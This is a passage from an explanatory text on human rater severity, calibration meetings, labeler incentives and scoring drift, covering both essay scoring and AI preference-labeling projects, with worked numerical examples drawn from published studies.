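The correction assumes that a rater is equally severe about everything, which is often false. In Eckes's data, scores for 38% of rater-criterion pairs differed significantly from what the rater's overall severity predicted. One of the Norwegian teachers was unexpectedly harsh on spelling and punctuation but lenient on content and structure. Her overall severity was close to average, so a single correction would have barely changed her scores.

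Raczynski objects to correcting individual scores at all, because a lenient scorer may judge a particular essay correctly, and the correction then makes a right score wrong. Suppose a scorer marks 60 essays in every 100 one point too high and gets the other 40 right. If the programme subtracts her average leniency of 0.6 points from all her scores, the 60 essays are still 0.4 points too high, and the 40 she scored correctly are now 0.6 points too low. The average squared error falls from 0.60 to 0.24, but 40 candidates lose a correct score.

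A testing programme therefore has good reason to follow Raczynski's alternative, which is to use the severity estimates to find doubtful scores near a pass mark and have experts read those essays again. An AI developer can be less cautious, because no one will appeal a summary's score and the developer usually cares about averages over many summaries, where the correction helps.

### Enough overlap to compare raters

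The model can separate a harsh rater from poor work only if raters have judged some of the same items. Suppose rater 1 gives chatbot X's answers an average of 4.0, and rater 3 gives chatbot Y's answers an average of 5.0. If no shared items connect the two raters, nobody can tell whether Y is better or rater 3 is more generous.

Now add rater 2, who scored 20 answers that rater 1 also scored and 20 others that rater 3 also scored. On the first set, rater 1 was 0.5 points lower than rater 2 on average. On the second, rater 2 was 0.7 points lower than rater 3. Rater 1 therefore seems to be 1.2 points harsher than rater 3, and by rater 3's standard X would score 5.2 and beat Y. (A Rasch model does the same thing in logits and uses all the connections at once.)

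However, the 0.2-point lead is not reliable. If the difference between two raters typically varies by 1.2 points from one answer to the next, each comparison based on 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.27 points, and combining the two comparisons raises it to 0.38. The gap between raters 1 and 3 could easily be anywhere from half a point to two points. Longer chains of raters add more error.

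Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest having three to five people judge each output, but collecting several ratings per item doesn't by itself make raters comparable. If one team of five rates only legal questions and another rates only poems, every answer has five ratings, but the two teams still can't be compared. The cheapest solution is to include a small set of the same items in everyone's queue. Hidden gold items, which are used to check accuracy, can also serve as this common set.

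### Nineteen summarizers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used this kind of correction to compare the 19 "systems" that had produced the news summaries in the OpenAI dataset. Most were language models, but one was a set of summaries written by people and another took the first three sentences of each article. The dataset holds 6,312 ratings, but it is unclear how many summaries or articles they cover, because the paper gives 639 as the number of summaries in one place and as the number of articles in another.

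Of the summaries, 371 had ratings from at least two labelers. The labelers' agreement, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. These values are low for trained raters, partly because so many of the scores were 7s. For accuracy, two labelers gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

The systems' ranking changed with the method of analysis. The best model by average raw score was T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries of news articles. A smaller model trained the same way came second, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After the correction for severity and central tendency, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the others and above the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that developers who rely on raw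 averages may choose the wrong system.

The paper also reports a simpler statistical model that doesn't account for raters. The best feedback-trained model had already moved from third place to second in that analysis, so raters' severity was not the only cause of the change.

A more serious difficulty is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each of the 19 systems and then compared the results, although separate fits don't share a common zero. In the Rasch equation, adding one logit to every rater's severity and one to every summary's quality leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero, usually by setting the raters' average severity to zero. Doing this separately for each system removes any difference in average severity between the groups of raters who judged them.

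In the following invented case, two systems are equally good, but harsh raters judged one and lenient raters judged the other.

| | True severity of its two raters | True quality | Estimated quality from a separate fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.5 and 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| System Y | −1.5 and −0.5 | 2 | 3 |

The separate fits treat both X's raters and Y's raters as average, so the whole difference in severity appears as a false difference in quality, which is the error the correction was supposed to remove. Setting the average quality to zero instead would be no better, because all 19 systems would then come out equal.

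The real data were less lopsided than this. Most labelers scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so the systems had largely the same labelers. That makes the separate fits easier to compare but the correction less necessary. A harsh labeler who scores every system lowers all their averages by about the same amount, so the raw averages still rank them correctly. The correction was needed where different systems had different labelers, and separate fits could not provide it there.

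Correcting for central tendency could still change the systems' ranking for good reason, since a labeler who avoids the ends of the scale hides differences between good and excellent systems. But the data for this correction were limited, at about 332 ratings per system if spread evenly. With 15 labelers and a seven-point scale, the model may have to estimate almost 90 numbers about the labelers, besides the quality of every summary. The labelers' estimated severity also varied between systems, perhaps because they were harsher on some, or perhaps because the estimates were noisy.

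The new ranking therefore illustrates what a correction could do, but it is not good evidence that the feedback-trained models were better. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include the system as a factor in a single model, but the data could not determine the estimates. Each summary belongs to only one system, so a model with separate terms for summary and system can shift quality freely between them, which may have caused the problem. A simpler approach that might work is to fit one model to all the summaries, with a single severity for each labeler, and average the estimated qualities by system afterwards. An analyst could then check whether the ranking holds when she leaves out one labeler at a time.

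### When to retrain and when to adjust

A scorer who is harsh on one essay and generous on the next needs retraining, because a statistical model has no consistent bias to subtract. So does someone who has misunderstood a criterion, such as a labeler who thinks "complete" means "long". Retraining can also fix a mistake that the whole pool shares, which the model can't correct because it only compares raters with one another.

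Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging people for retraining if they are in the most extreme 5% on any measure. This may suit a pool of thousands, but in a pool of 15 it would flag the harshest and the most lenient labeler even if all 15 were excellent. A limit in score points makes more sense, such as half a point from the average on the common items.

Statistical adjustment suits raters who are consistent, differ mainly in severity and have enough items in common. It is also the only option for old data. OpenAI can't retrain the labelers who scored those summaries, but anyone with the ratings can still estimate how severe each labeler was. Adjustment also suits raters like the Norwegian teachers, who knew the official standard and sometimes disagreed with it, because more training might only teach them to hide their disagreement.

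A programme that scores continuously should usually train its scorers first, which makes them predictable, and then use a statistical model to correct for their remaining severity. It has to re-estimate that severity after every round of training. If a labeler used to score a full point too low and retraining cuts this to 0.3 points, a developer who still adds a point to her scores will make them 0.7 points too high. Severity can also change over months without retraining, so an estimate from spring may be wrong by autumn.

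When labelers only choose between two answers, their severity mostly cancels out, so a developer has little reason to pay to adjust for it. The money would be better spent training labelers on the criteria or writing a clearer guideline. If nearly all labelers disagree about the same kind of pair, the developer should clarify the guideline first.

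## Calibration meetings and raters' incentives

A clearer guideline helps only people who intend to follow it. Suppose the head of the dispatch office, the invented manager with eight staff, gives a driver 4 out of 5 for reliability when she should get a 3 by the company's standard. He may believe that a 4 means "turns up and does the job", in which case a few examples would correct him. Or he may understand the scale well enough to pass any test on it, and know that she has earned a 3, but give her a 4 anyway. With a 3 she would lose her bonus, and he would have to tell her so and then go on sharing an office with her.

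In 1997 Jawahar and Williams reviewed earlier research and concluded that raters are more lenient when pay or promotion depends on their ratings than when the ratings serve only research or staff development. Ignorance can't easily explain that difference, since a bonus doesn't change what a rater knows about the standard. The finding also limits what employers can learn from the training experiments. The students in those experiments rated managers on video whom they would never meet and had no reason to be kind to, so their training only had to supply knowledge.

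Grabner, Künneke and Moers (2020), in *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, describe two motives for inflated marks. A supervisor may raise only the marks of his weakest people because giving bad news is unpleasant, or he may raise marks more widely because a good team makes him look good. Suppose four employees deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5. A supervisor avoiding bad news might give 3, 3, 4 and 5, while one trying to look good might give 3, 4, 5 and 5. Grabner and colleagues treat the first motive as a lack of skill and the second as opportunism. "Skill" is slightly misleading, because a supervisor who knows the right mark but can't bring himself to give it doesn't need more training on the scale.

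### How the meetings run

Strategic Finance's *Employee appraisals and the calibration process* describes how one large multinational calibrates its ratings. Supervisors first rate their own staff. The company then groups similar jobs into one bonus pool and assigns each pool a committee, made up mostly of managers one level above the supervisors. The committee agrees on what each rating level requires, reviews every rating in the pool, and changes those it considers too high or too low. Supervisors tell employees the result only after this review.

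The first part of that meeting teaches a standard. The rest affects supervisors' motives, because a supervisor who expects senior managers to question his ratings has a reason to give ones he can defend. Employers' guidance covers both. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Performance Calibration* recommends ground rules that let people challenge one another and checks that hold leaders accountable for their evaluations. The State of Missouri's *Using the Director View on the Evaluation Dashboard* (2020) tells directors to look for supervisors with inflated scores, and for employees whom a supervisor flagged as at risk of failing but did not score low. A supervisor who flags an employee has noticed the problem, so a high score probably doesn't come from failing to see it.

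Annotation projects hold a simpler kind of meeting. Na, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, had two annotators code what distressed people said in supportive conversations, using nine codes for psychological defences such as denial or humor. In each of four rounds, the annotators independently coded ten dialogues, then met to review their disagreements and update the codebook. This approach is based on the assumption that annotators disagree because they understand the codebook differently, so it does nothing about an annotator who understands it but rushes.

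### What committees change in companies

*The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* (Demeré, Sedatole and Woods, 2019) examines the multinational's ratings before and after the committees reviewed them. The committees changed about a quarter of the ratings, and they lowered ratings more often and by larger amounts than they raised them. They tended to lower the ratings given by supervisors who rated higher than average and raise those given by supervisors who rated lower, which made ratings more consistent across supervisors. A news release about the study, *Employee performance evaluations can be improved with calibration committees*, adds that employees saw the process as fair, but that the ratings became more compressed.

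Moving supervisors' ratings towards the company average makes them more accurate only if the teams are about equally good. Suppose the company average is 3.6 and two supervisors both give an average of 4.2. One has an ordinary team and rates it generously, while the other has an excellent team and rates it accurately. If a committee takes 0.4 points off both sets of ratings, the generous supervisor's error falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but the accurate supervisor's rises from zero to 0.4. The ratings look more consistent, but the average error is still 0.3 points. A committee can avoid this only if its members know something about the teams besides their ratings.

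There is some sign that calibration meetings make ratings more accurate. In two field studies, ratings made after the meeting correlated more strongly with other measures of job performance than ratings made before it. They were also less lenient and varied less with the individual rater. The stronger correlation is the closest thing to evidence of better accuracy, but managers had discussed some of those performance measures in the meeting and may simply have adjusted their ratings to match. The managers also reported a clearer common standard, more accountability and more information about the employees, any of which could have caused the improvement.

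In *Why Managers Shouldn't Have the Final Say in Performance Reviews*, an article about their research, Demeré, Sedatole and Woods report that supervisors whose ratings had been cut by a committee gave lower ratings the following year, but lowered them by less than the committee had. A supervisor who had learned and accepted the committee's standard would presumably have lowered them by the full amount, unless the employee had improved. Supervisors who lower them by less may still want to be generous, or may expect another cut and leave room for it.

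A company can also hold supervisors accountable for their ratings. Grabner and colleagues analysed the records of 952 supervisors at an international professional service firm from 2010 to 2012. Committees there decided ratings, pay and promotions, including the supervisors' own. Supervisors whose ratings showed signs of deliberate inflation received lower performance ratings themselves. Those who distinguished more sharply between strong and weak staff were more likely to be promoted.

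These consequences give a supervisor a reason not to inflate ratings, which a workshop on the rating scale cannot do. But the firm had no target scores for its employees, so the study shows what the committees rewarded, not whether the ratings became more accurate. An ambitious supervisor could spread out his ratings without examining anyone's work more closely, much as some of Pulakos's students did after error training, and a supervisor with an excellent team might appear to be inflating ratings.

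Committee members have interests as well. Bol, de Aguiar and Lill (2019), in *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings*, identify an incentive conflict inherent in calibration. If supervisors of the same rank review one another's ratings, for example, a supervisor who argues for lowering the rating of a colleague's best employee may free bonus money for his own team. Two supervisors may also quietly agree not to challenge each other's ratings.

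### Rising agreement in annotation projects

Several recent AI projects publish agreement figures for each round of calibration. In *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 20 graduate-level annotators watched AI-generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. They scored each video from 1 to 5 on physical realism and, separately, on how well it carried out the instruction. They first completed four practice rounds of 100 videos each, and reviewers gave them feedback on their disagreements. This is closer to the expert feedback in frame-of-reference training than to a meeting of equals.

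In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) and a colleague each judged whether AI customer-service agents had followed company policy in 120 conversations from tau2-bench, a test of such agents. They agreed too rarely, so they held one meeting to settle the criterion and judged the same conversations again.

| Project | Measure | Result in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Exact agreement | 32.8%, 39.0%, 38.3%, 52.9% |
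| Na and colleagues | Kappa | 0.496, 0.426, 0.642, 0.667 |
| Im | Raw agreement | 65.0%, 74.2% |
| Im | Kappa | 0.317, 0.306 |

All of these annotators gave scores or codes rather than choosing the better of two answers. No project had a comparison group that did the same work without feedback or a meeting, so the increases could have causes other than a better grasp of the standard.

Practice is the most obvious alternative explanation for the rise in agreement. By the fourth round, the RoboJudge annotators knew the form and the typical faults of generated videos, and might have agreed more even without feedback. But practice doesn't explain the pattern very well, because people usually improve most at the start, whereas agreement fell slightly in the third round and then jumped by almost 15 percentage points. Easier videos in the last round or one useful decision about the rubric could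 also have produced such a jump.

Annotators can also agree more by using fewer scores. Two people who ignored the videos and each tossed a coin to choose between 3 and 4 would give the same score 50% of the time and never differ by more than a point. In the last round, the RoboJudge annotators gave the same score 52.9% of the time and came within a point 92.1% of the time. They were not choosing at random between two scores, since the finished benchmark contains scores across the whole range. But a project that reports rising agreement should also report how widely annotators spread their scores in each round.

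In the psychological-defence project, the task itself changed. Na and colleagues simplified the protocol after the first round and updated the codebook after every round. Kappa dipped in the second round and then rose sharply. Each round covered only about 115 statements, so each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.12 if the codes were as common in training as in the finished dataset. Chance could explain the dip and the small rise at the end, but it is less likely to explain the jump from 0.426 to 0.642. The simpler protocol and clearer codebook may have contributed more to that jump than anything the annotators learned about defences. A developer would be happy with either cause, but the difference matters when new annotators join, because a better codebook helps them at once and other people's learning doesn't.

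### One meeting in detail

The tau2-bench study shows best how a meeting can raise agreement without making two people see the same faults. Im and the colleague decided at the meeting that a conversation complied with policy if everything was in order at the end, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake. Under this more forgiving rule, both annotators found more conversations compliant. Readers can work out the counts from the published agreement statistics.

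| Verdicts on 120 conversations | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Both found it compliant | 48 | 76 |
| Both found a violation | 30 | 13 |
| They disagreed | 42 | 31 |

The annotators agreed on 78 conversations before the meeting and 89 after it, entirely because they gave more compliant verdicts. Before the meeting, at least one annotator found a violation in 72 conversations, and both did in 30 of those (42%). Afterwards, at least one found a violation in 44, and both did in 13 of those (30%). The label was meant to catch violations, but the annotators had become less likely to agree on which conversations broke the rules. This is why kappa did not improve.

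The new rule may still be the right one, since a customer whose booking is correct at the end of the call may not care that the agent nearly cancelled it. But the two rounds measured agreement on different questions, so the rise from 65.0% to 74.2% doesn't show that the annotators became better at answering either. Using the same 120 conversations in both rounds ensured that the second set was not easier, but it also let the annotators remember their earlier judgments.

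Im then settled the remaining disagreements with the colleague in a further meeting and recorded a written justification for each decision. Of the 31 conversations still in dispute on policy, 24 were labeled violations and 7 compliant. The final total of 83 compliant conversations matches the stricter annotator's original count. This would happen if the stricter annotator's label had been adopted in every dispute, but other combinations of decisions would give the same total. Im released the original labels and the justifications, so anyone can check how the disputes were resolved.

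### Agreement with a confident colleague

When people discuss a judgment, they may move towards the view of whoever speaks first, knows most or sounds most certain. Suppose four labelers comparing the two answers about freezing cooked rice have chosen the longer one, and a fifth has chosen the shorter one because the longer one is unsafe. If a senior labeler opens the discussion by praising the longer answer's completeness, the fifth may decide that she has misunderstood the guideline, and all five will then agree on the unsafe answer. Asking everyone to write down a choice and a reason before the discussion keeps a record of her objection, but it doesn't stop her from giving way later.

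Independent work after the meeting is only a partial safeguard. Na's two annotators coded each new set of dialogues separately, so neither could copy the other's answers. But both could still have applied one person's interpretation from the meeting, which would have raised kappa even if that interpretation was wrong.

Research on grant review shows why a single group can't detect this problem. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, four panels of experienced reviewers for the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency, scored the same applications. Reviewers within each panel agreed more after their discussion, but the panels agreed less with one another. Part of the explanation was "score calibration talk", in which reviewers discuss what a score should mean and whether somebody's score fits his comments. Each panel seems to have developed its own standard.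 If there had been only one panel, its organisers would have seen agreement rise and considered the discussion a success.

An annotation project could borrow this design by splitting its labelers into two groups that discuss the same practice pairs in separate rooms. Everyone would then judge new pairs alone. If labelers had learned the guideline, agreement between the groups should rise along with agreement inside them, and so should accuracy on gold pairs. A third group that judged the practice pairs without any discussion would show how much came from practice. (Whether the groups ought to agree at all is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

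*Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test because it measured accuracy, by comparing raters' codes with those of three experts. The raters, seven graduate students in clinical psychology, coded how chatbots answered people with mental-health problems in one set of conversations, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and then coded a different set.

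Agreement with the experts rose for all six reviewers whom the project kept, by between 0.8 and 7.8 percentage points. The seventh reviewer's agreement fell by 0.9 points to the lowest in the second round, and that reviewer did not join the final panel. Average agreement across all seven rose from 73.6% to 77.4%. Dropping the seventh reviewer raised it to 78.8%, so more than a quarter of the total improvement came from selection.

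Of the six who stayed, the two who gained most had also started lowest, so chance may explain part of their gain. The second set may also have been easier. But conformity among the students can't easily explain why they came closer to the expert codes they were trying to match, so this modest gain is better evidence of learning than the much larger rises in agreement elsewhere.

Raters can still differ greatly in severity after a calibration meeting. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, had three contractors score 209 recordings of voice assistants after a structured calibration meeting. On a five-point scale for clarity of speech, one contractor averaged 3.74 and another 4.85. The gap for audio clarity was about as large. Agreement corrected for chance was close to zero on all eight scales, which Sayyad and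 colleagues attributed to the large number of high scores. Many high scores do lower such statistics, but they don't explain why two people who heard the same recordings differed by more than a point on average. Nobody measured the contractors' severity before the meeting, so the gap may have been even wider then.

### Labelers who know better

A preference labeler doesn't have to face the model whose answer she rejects, so she has little reason to inflate ratings out of kindness, as managers do. But she may have other reasons to ignore the standard, such as how she is paid.

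Consider a hypothetical labeler who earns $4 for each pair of long answers. If she reads carefully, she needs 12 minutes per pair, earns $20 an hour and chooses correctly 85% of the time. If she skims, she needs 4 minutes, earns $60 an hour and is right 72% of the time. Further training might raise her accuracy to 90% when she reads carefully, but it wouldn't improve her accuracy on the pairs she skims or reduce the extra $40 an hour she earns by skimming. An hourly wage with a target of 15 pairs an hour would encourage skimming in much the same way. There seems to be no published trial of how piece rates or speed targets affect preference labels. A developer could run one cheaply by paying some labelers by the pair and others by the hour for the same work.

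Checks on labelers also create incentives. The report-comparison project flagged any judgment made in under three minutes, which catches a hasty labeler until she learns to leave the page open while she does something else. A labeler who recognises the project's hidden gold pairs from the calibration set can read those carefully and skim the rest, so that her measured accuracy is 85% and her real accuracy is 72%. Repeating the calibration exercise would make this worse, because she would recognise the gold pairs more easily. New gold pairs that look like ordinary work would help.

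Some projects check labelers against one another because they have no gold pairs. Suppose a pharmacist working as a labeler spots a wrong dose in an otherwise attractive answer, and she expects each of the two other labelers to have a 70% chance of missing it. If she rejects the answer, she will be alone in the minority 49% of the time. If she accepts it, she will be alone only 9% of the time. If the company withholds pay or future work from labelers who are often in the minority, she has an incentive to accept the answer. More training would not remove that incentive, since she already understands the guideline better than her colleagues do.

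### Copying a model's opinion

A labeler can also ask a chatbot which answer is better. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions. Blocking copy and paste or showing the task as an image reduces this use but doesn't end it. Those figures are for written answers, and people may have less reason to seek help when the task takes a single click. But many projects also ask labelers to explain their choices in writing, and trainers who rely on those explanations to see how a labeler thinks may be reading a chatbot's explanation.

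Labelers who copy a model's answers to save time usually know that the developer wants their own opinions, so this is mainly a problem of motive. It is also hard to catch by testing accuracy. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers did text-coding tasks taken from published research, with copying and pasting disabled and several checks against bots. Language models agreed with the original human coders more than these workers did. A worker who secretly copied a good model might therefore pass more accuracy checks than one who worked honestly.

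The same study suggests that laziness does not explain every poor label. The crowdworkers disagreed more often about texts that were also ambiguous to the models or to the human coders. Two randomly chosen crowdworker labels were 14 percentage points more likely to differ on the texts where the models agreed least than on those where they agreed most. People who clicked at random would have disagreed about equally on every text, so many of these workers were probably reading the texts, and better examples might have helped them.

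Some projects show annotators a label suggested by a model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators made more than 7,000 judgments on subjective tasks, some of them with a language model's suggestion. Annotators adopted the suggestions so often that the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's. They did not work faster, but they felt more confident. Copying to save effort should have made them faster, so it seems more likely that they considered the suggestions and found them persuasive, which would make this more a matter of trust than of motive.

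Training labelers to be sceptical of suggestions might help a little, but removing the suggestions is simpler. In the psychological-defence project, the two annotators saw suggestions from an AI system during the main work and reached a kappa of 0.639. They didn't see each other's codes, but both saw the same kind of suggestions, so some of their agreement may have come from the system. A project that needs suggestions to save money can show them only after the labeler has made a first choice, and keep both the first and final choices. It should also avoid using the resulting labels to evaluate the model that made the suggestions. In the experiment with 410 annotators, the model looked much better when evaluated on such labels than on labels from people who had worked alone.

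### Finding out which problem it is

A developer can test whether labelers make mistakes because they misunderstand the guideline or because of their incentives by changing the incentives and keeping the training the same. It would randomly assign some labelers to work as usual and tell the others in advance that experts will check every pair and that each correct choice earns a bonus. If accuracy is, say, 72% in the first group and 85% in the second, the labelers already knew how to apply the guideline, and the developer should look at its pay, targets and checks. If accuracy is about the same in both groups, the labelers probably need better examples or a clearer guideline. Detecting a 13-point difference like this one would take about 150 judgments in each group, and more if labelers vary widely in ability.

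Labelers have to complete the batch under supervision or on a computer without access to a chatbot. Otherwise the bonus would also reward copying a chatbot's answers, and a rise in accuracy could come from the chatbot.

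## Drift after training, and what feedback does about it

A labeler who understands the guideline and has good reason to follow it can still apply it differently in June than in March. This drift is usually unintentional, so asking her whether her standard has changed is unlikely to reveal it.

### How a standard moves

Raters can become less reliable as soon as training ends. In the experiment reported in *Effects of instructional set and experimental influence on observer reliability* (1973), observers recorded behavior in a laboratory simulation of field observation. Their reliability fell when they moved from training to collecting data, whether the experimenters used no checks, random checks or spot checks. In the spot-check group, reliability was higher on the days of a check than just before or after. Those observers could evidently still do the work properly, so forgetting can't fully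 explain the decline.

Fatigue can lower accuracy within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from people who each sorted 200 small images into categories. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but for 18 people it fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half of the session to the second. One annotator, who passed eight of ten attention checks, improved over the first images, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. A test at the start of the session would not have detected the decline.

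Recent items also affect judgment, since an average essay looks better after a poor one. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes a study by Hughes and Keeling (1984) in which 156 college students scored essays using model essays as a guide. The model essays did not reduce this contrast effect. If essays arrive in random order, contrast mostly adds noise. It becomes drift when the whole queue improves, because each answer then tends to follow a stronger one than it would have earlier.

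Familiarity changes what raters notice, so a phrase that seems lively in the first answer may annoy them by the five hundredth. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether examples of antithesis in research papers were annoying. One of them found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so gradual tiredness probably wasn't the cause. The researchers analyzed the first batch before the second was labeled, which may have made the annotator more alert to the pattern, but the second batch could also have contained worse examples.

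This annotator gave the same label to 67 of 80 hidden repeat items. Only two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which is too few changes to distinguish drift from chance.

A rater's standard can shift when the mix of items changes, even if the items themselves look the same. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them and paid them to resist it. Judgments of threatening faces and unethical research proposals shifted in the same way.

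### One rater or the whole pool

Comparing raters' scores can reveal when one rater drifts, but not when all of them drift together. Suppose two raters score five answers in March and again in June. The target scores are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Answers on which the raters agree | Scores that match the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
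| June, if only rater 2 becomes a point harsher | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| June, if both become a point harsher | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 10 |

In the last row, agreement is as high as it was in March, although nearly every score is wrong. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because kappa is also unchanged. Kazdin (1977), in *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment*, argued more generally that agreement figures are credible only if researchers have first removed the biases that can distort them.

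A labeler who judges both answers one point more harshly will still prefer the same one, but preference labelers can drift together in what they value. Suppose they compare equally accurate answers of different lengths, and each labeler independently picks the longer one 70% of the time in March but only 30% in June. Two labelers would agree on 58% of pairs in both months, so their agreement rate would not reveal the drift. A reward model based only on length would learn to score the longer answer 0.85 points higher from the March labels and 0.85 points lower from the June labels. If the developer pooled equal numbers of both, the model would learn no preference for either length, which is wrong for both months.

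Teams of raters come to share their own standards. In *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017) studied 567 raters in 110 teams, who scored 22 exam papers for A-levels, the English school-leaving qualification. They measured how far each rater's scores were from those of the principal examiner, who set the official standard. After allowing for the type of rubric, the rater's team accounted for 16% of the remaining variation and the individual rater for 6%. Baird and colleagues suggest that supervisors had created "scoring cultures" during training. The data come from the start of scoring, so they show that teams departed from the standard together, but not whether they moved further away later.

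### How much essay scorers drift

Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed 16 raters who scored the writing of 8,285 elementary school pupils over seven days. They used a many-facet Rasch model to estimate each rater's severity on each day. According to Park, severity differed significantly between raters and between days for the same rater. Ten of the 16 raters were significantly more or less severe on the last day than on the first.

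*Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) studied a national writing test for 14-year-olds in England. The raters as a whole showed no significant drift in severity, but individual raters' severity was unstable over time. This is compatible with Congdon and McQueen's result, because the average can stay the same when some raters become harsher and others more lenient. A steady average is therefore weak evidence that each rater is steady. In *Rater Discrepancy in the Spanish University Entrance Examination* (Amengual Pizarro, 2004), 32 raters scored the same ten compositions twice. Scores did not change significantly, but the raters differed substantially in harshness and consistency.

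Studies over longer periods have found both lasting differences between raters and changes in individual raters. Eckes cites Fitzpatrick and colleagues (1998), who found that differences in severity persisted in groups of raters across three years. But *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, which covers a national English examination from 2002 to 2014, reports that individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, so one year's figures were a poor guide to the next year's. Park also describes McKinley and Boulet's (2004) study of a clinical skills test, in which some raters who had seemed stable over days or weeks drifted over three months.

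These changes limit how long a developer or testing programme can rely on an estimate of a rater's severity. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) tested adjustments for severity on an American medical licensing examination. According to Park, the adjustments worked well within one or two months, but after five or six they were ineffective and could make the scores worse.

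Statistically clear drift can still have little practical effect. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports on three years of scoring in mathematics and English. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, scoring of short English answers became slightly harsher, and essay scoring became harsher on some traits and more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on a pupil's result was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. But essays were only part of these tests, and opposite changes partly cancel in a total. A reward model trained mainly on human labels has less other data to dilute the drift.

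Park's simulations suggest that drift in raters' ability to tell essays of different quality apart deserves the most attention. His model measures this ability for each rater, along with her cut-offs, which determine how good an essay must seem to earn each score. When raters' cut-offs moved, the model still classified essays almost as accurately as before. Changes in their ability to tell essays apart affected accuracy more, because a model cannot recover a difference that a rater no longer notices.

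### What feedback and retraining achieved

Wilson and Case (2000) studied drift among raters who received feedback based on their severity in each half-day of scoring. Park reports that significant drift remained and that the feedback helped some raters more than others.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, extended that work by estimating raters' severity in five successive periods of scoring a Californian examination. They gave the results to table leaders, who interpreted them and reported to their raters. Raters' severity drifted towards the average, but a planned comparison with raters who received no feedback failed, apparently because the table leaders passed information to both groups. The study therefore can't show whether the feedback worked, and some of the drift may have been chance.

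Knoch (2011) gave experienced raters of an English test for health professionals individual feedback over several rounds and found little effect on their ratings. Huang and Chen, in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment* (2022), randomly assigned 93 native Chinese speakers with no rating experience to receive feedback once, twice or not at all. Feedback did help these beginners maintain a reduction in severity and leniency. Those who received it once also maintained a reduction in misfit, meaning their scores departed less from the pattern the statistical model predicted. The beginners probably had more to correct than Knoch's raters, although the tests and the feedback also differed.

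Volkov, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Rating Effectiveness of Personalized vs. Non-personalized Feedback to On-line Raters*, tested automated feedback for people who score English speaking and writing tests online. They judged the feedback effective, "though not uniformly stable". Most of them worked for the testing company that used the method, but their caveat fits the uneven results elsewhere.

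Delayed feedback may explain some of the weak results. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) points out that raters rarely learn immediately whether a score was right, because preparing such feedback takes so much work. A rater who hears on Friday that she was too harsh on Tuesday may no longer remember which essays she misjudged.

Feedback can also cause overcorrection. Suppose a rater is neither harsh nor lenient overall, but her individual scores typically miss the target by about a point in either direction. If each feedback report covers ten essays, about one report in three will show her as at least 0.3 points too harsh or too lenient, purely by chance. If she then shifts all her scores by that amount, she introduces the kind of error the feedback was meant to remove. With 40 essays per report, only about 6% of reports would show an error that large.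 Less frequent feedback based on more items is therefore safer for raters whose scores are already close to the targets.

The effect of feedback also depends on whose scores the rater is compared with. In the A-level study, supervisors could see the rater's original score when they re-scored scripts. On papers with a single overall score, raters were typically 2.0 percentage points away from their supervisor's score but 2.7 away from the principal examiner's. Feedback from those supervisors would have understated the raters' errors and could have reinforced the team's own standard. Comparing a labeler only with her colleagues has a similar weakness, because if she alone kept to the original guideline while the others drifted, she would be told she was wrong.

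Retraining with old benchmark items can correct shared drift if trainers keep the original target scores and explanations, but it probably won't keep raters consistent permanently. Lumley and McNamara found that raters still differed in severity after repeated training, and recommended estimating rater severity again at every test administration.

### When the answers keep improving

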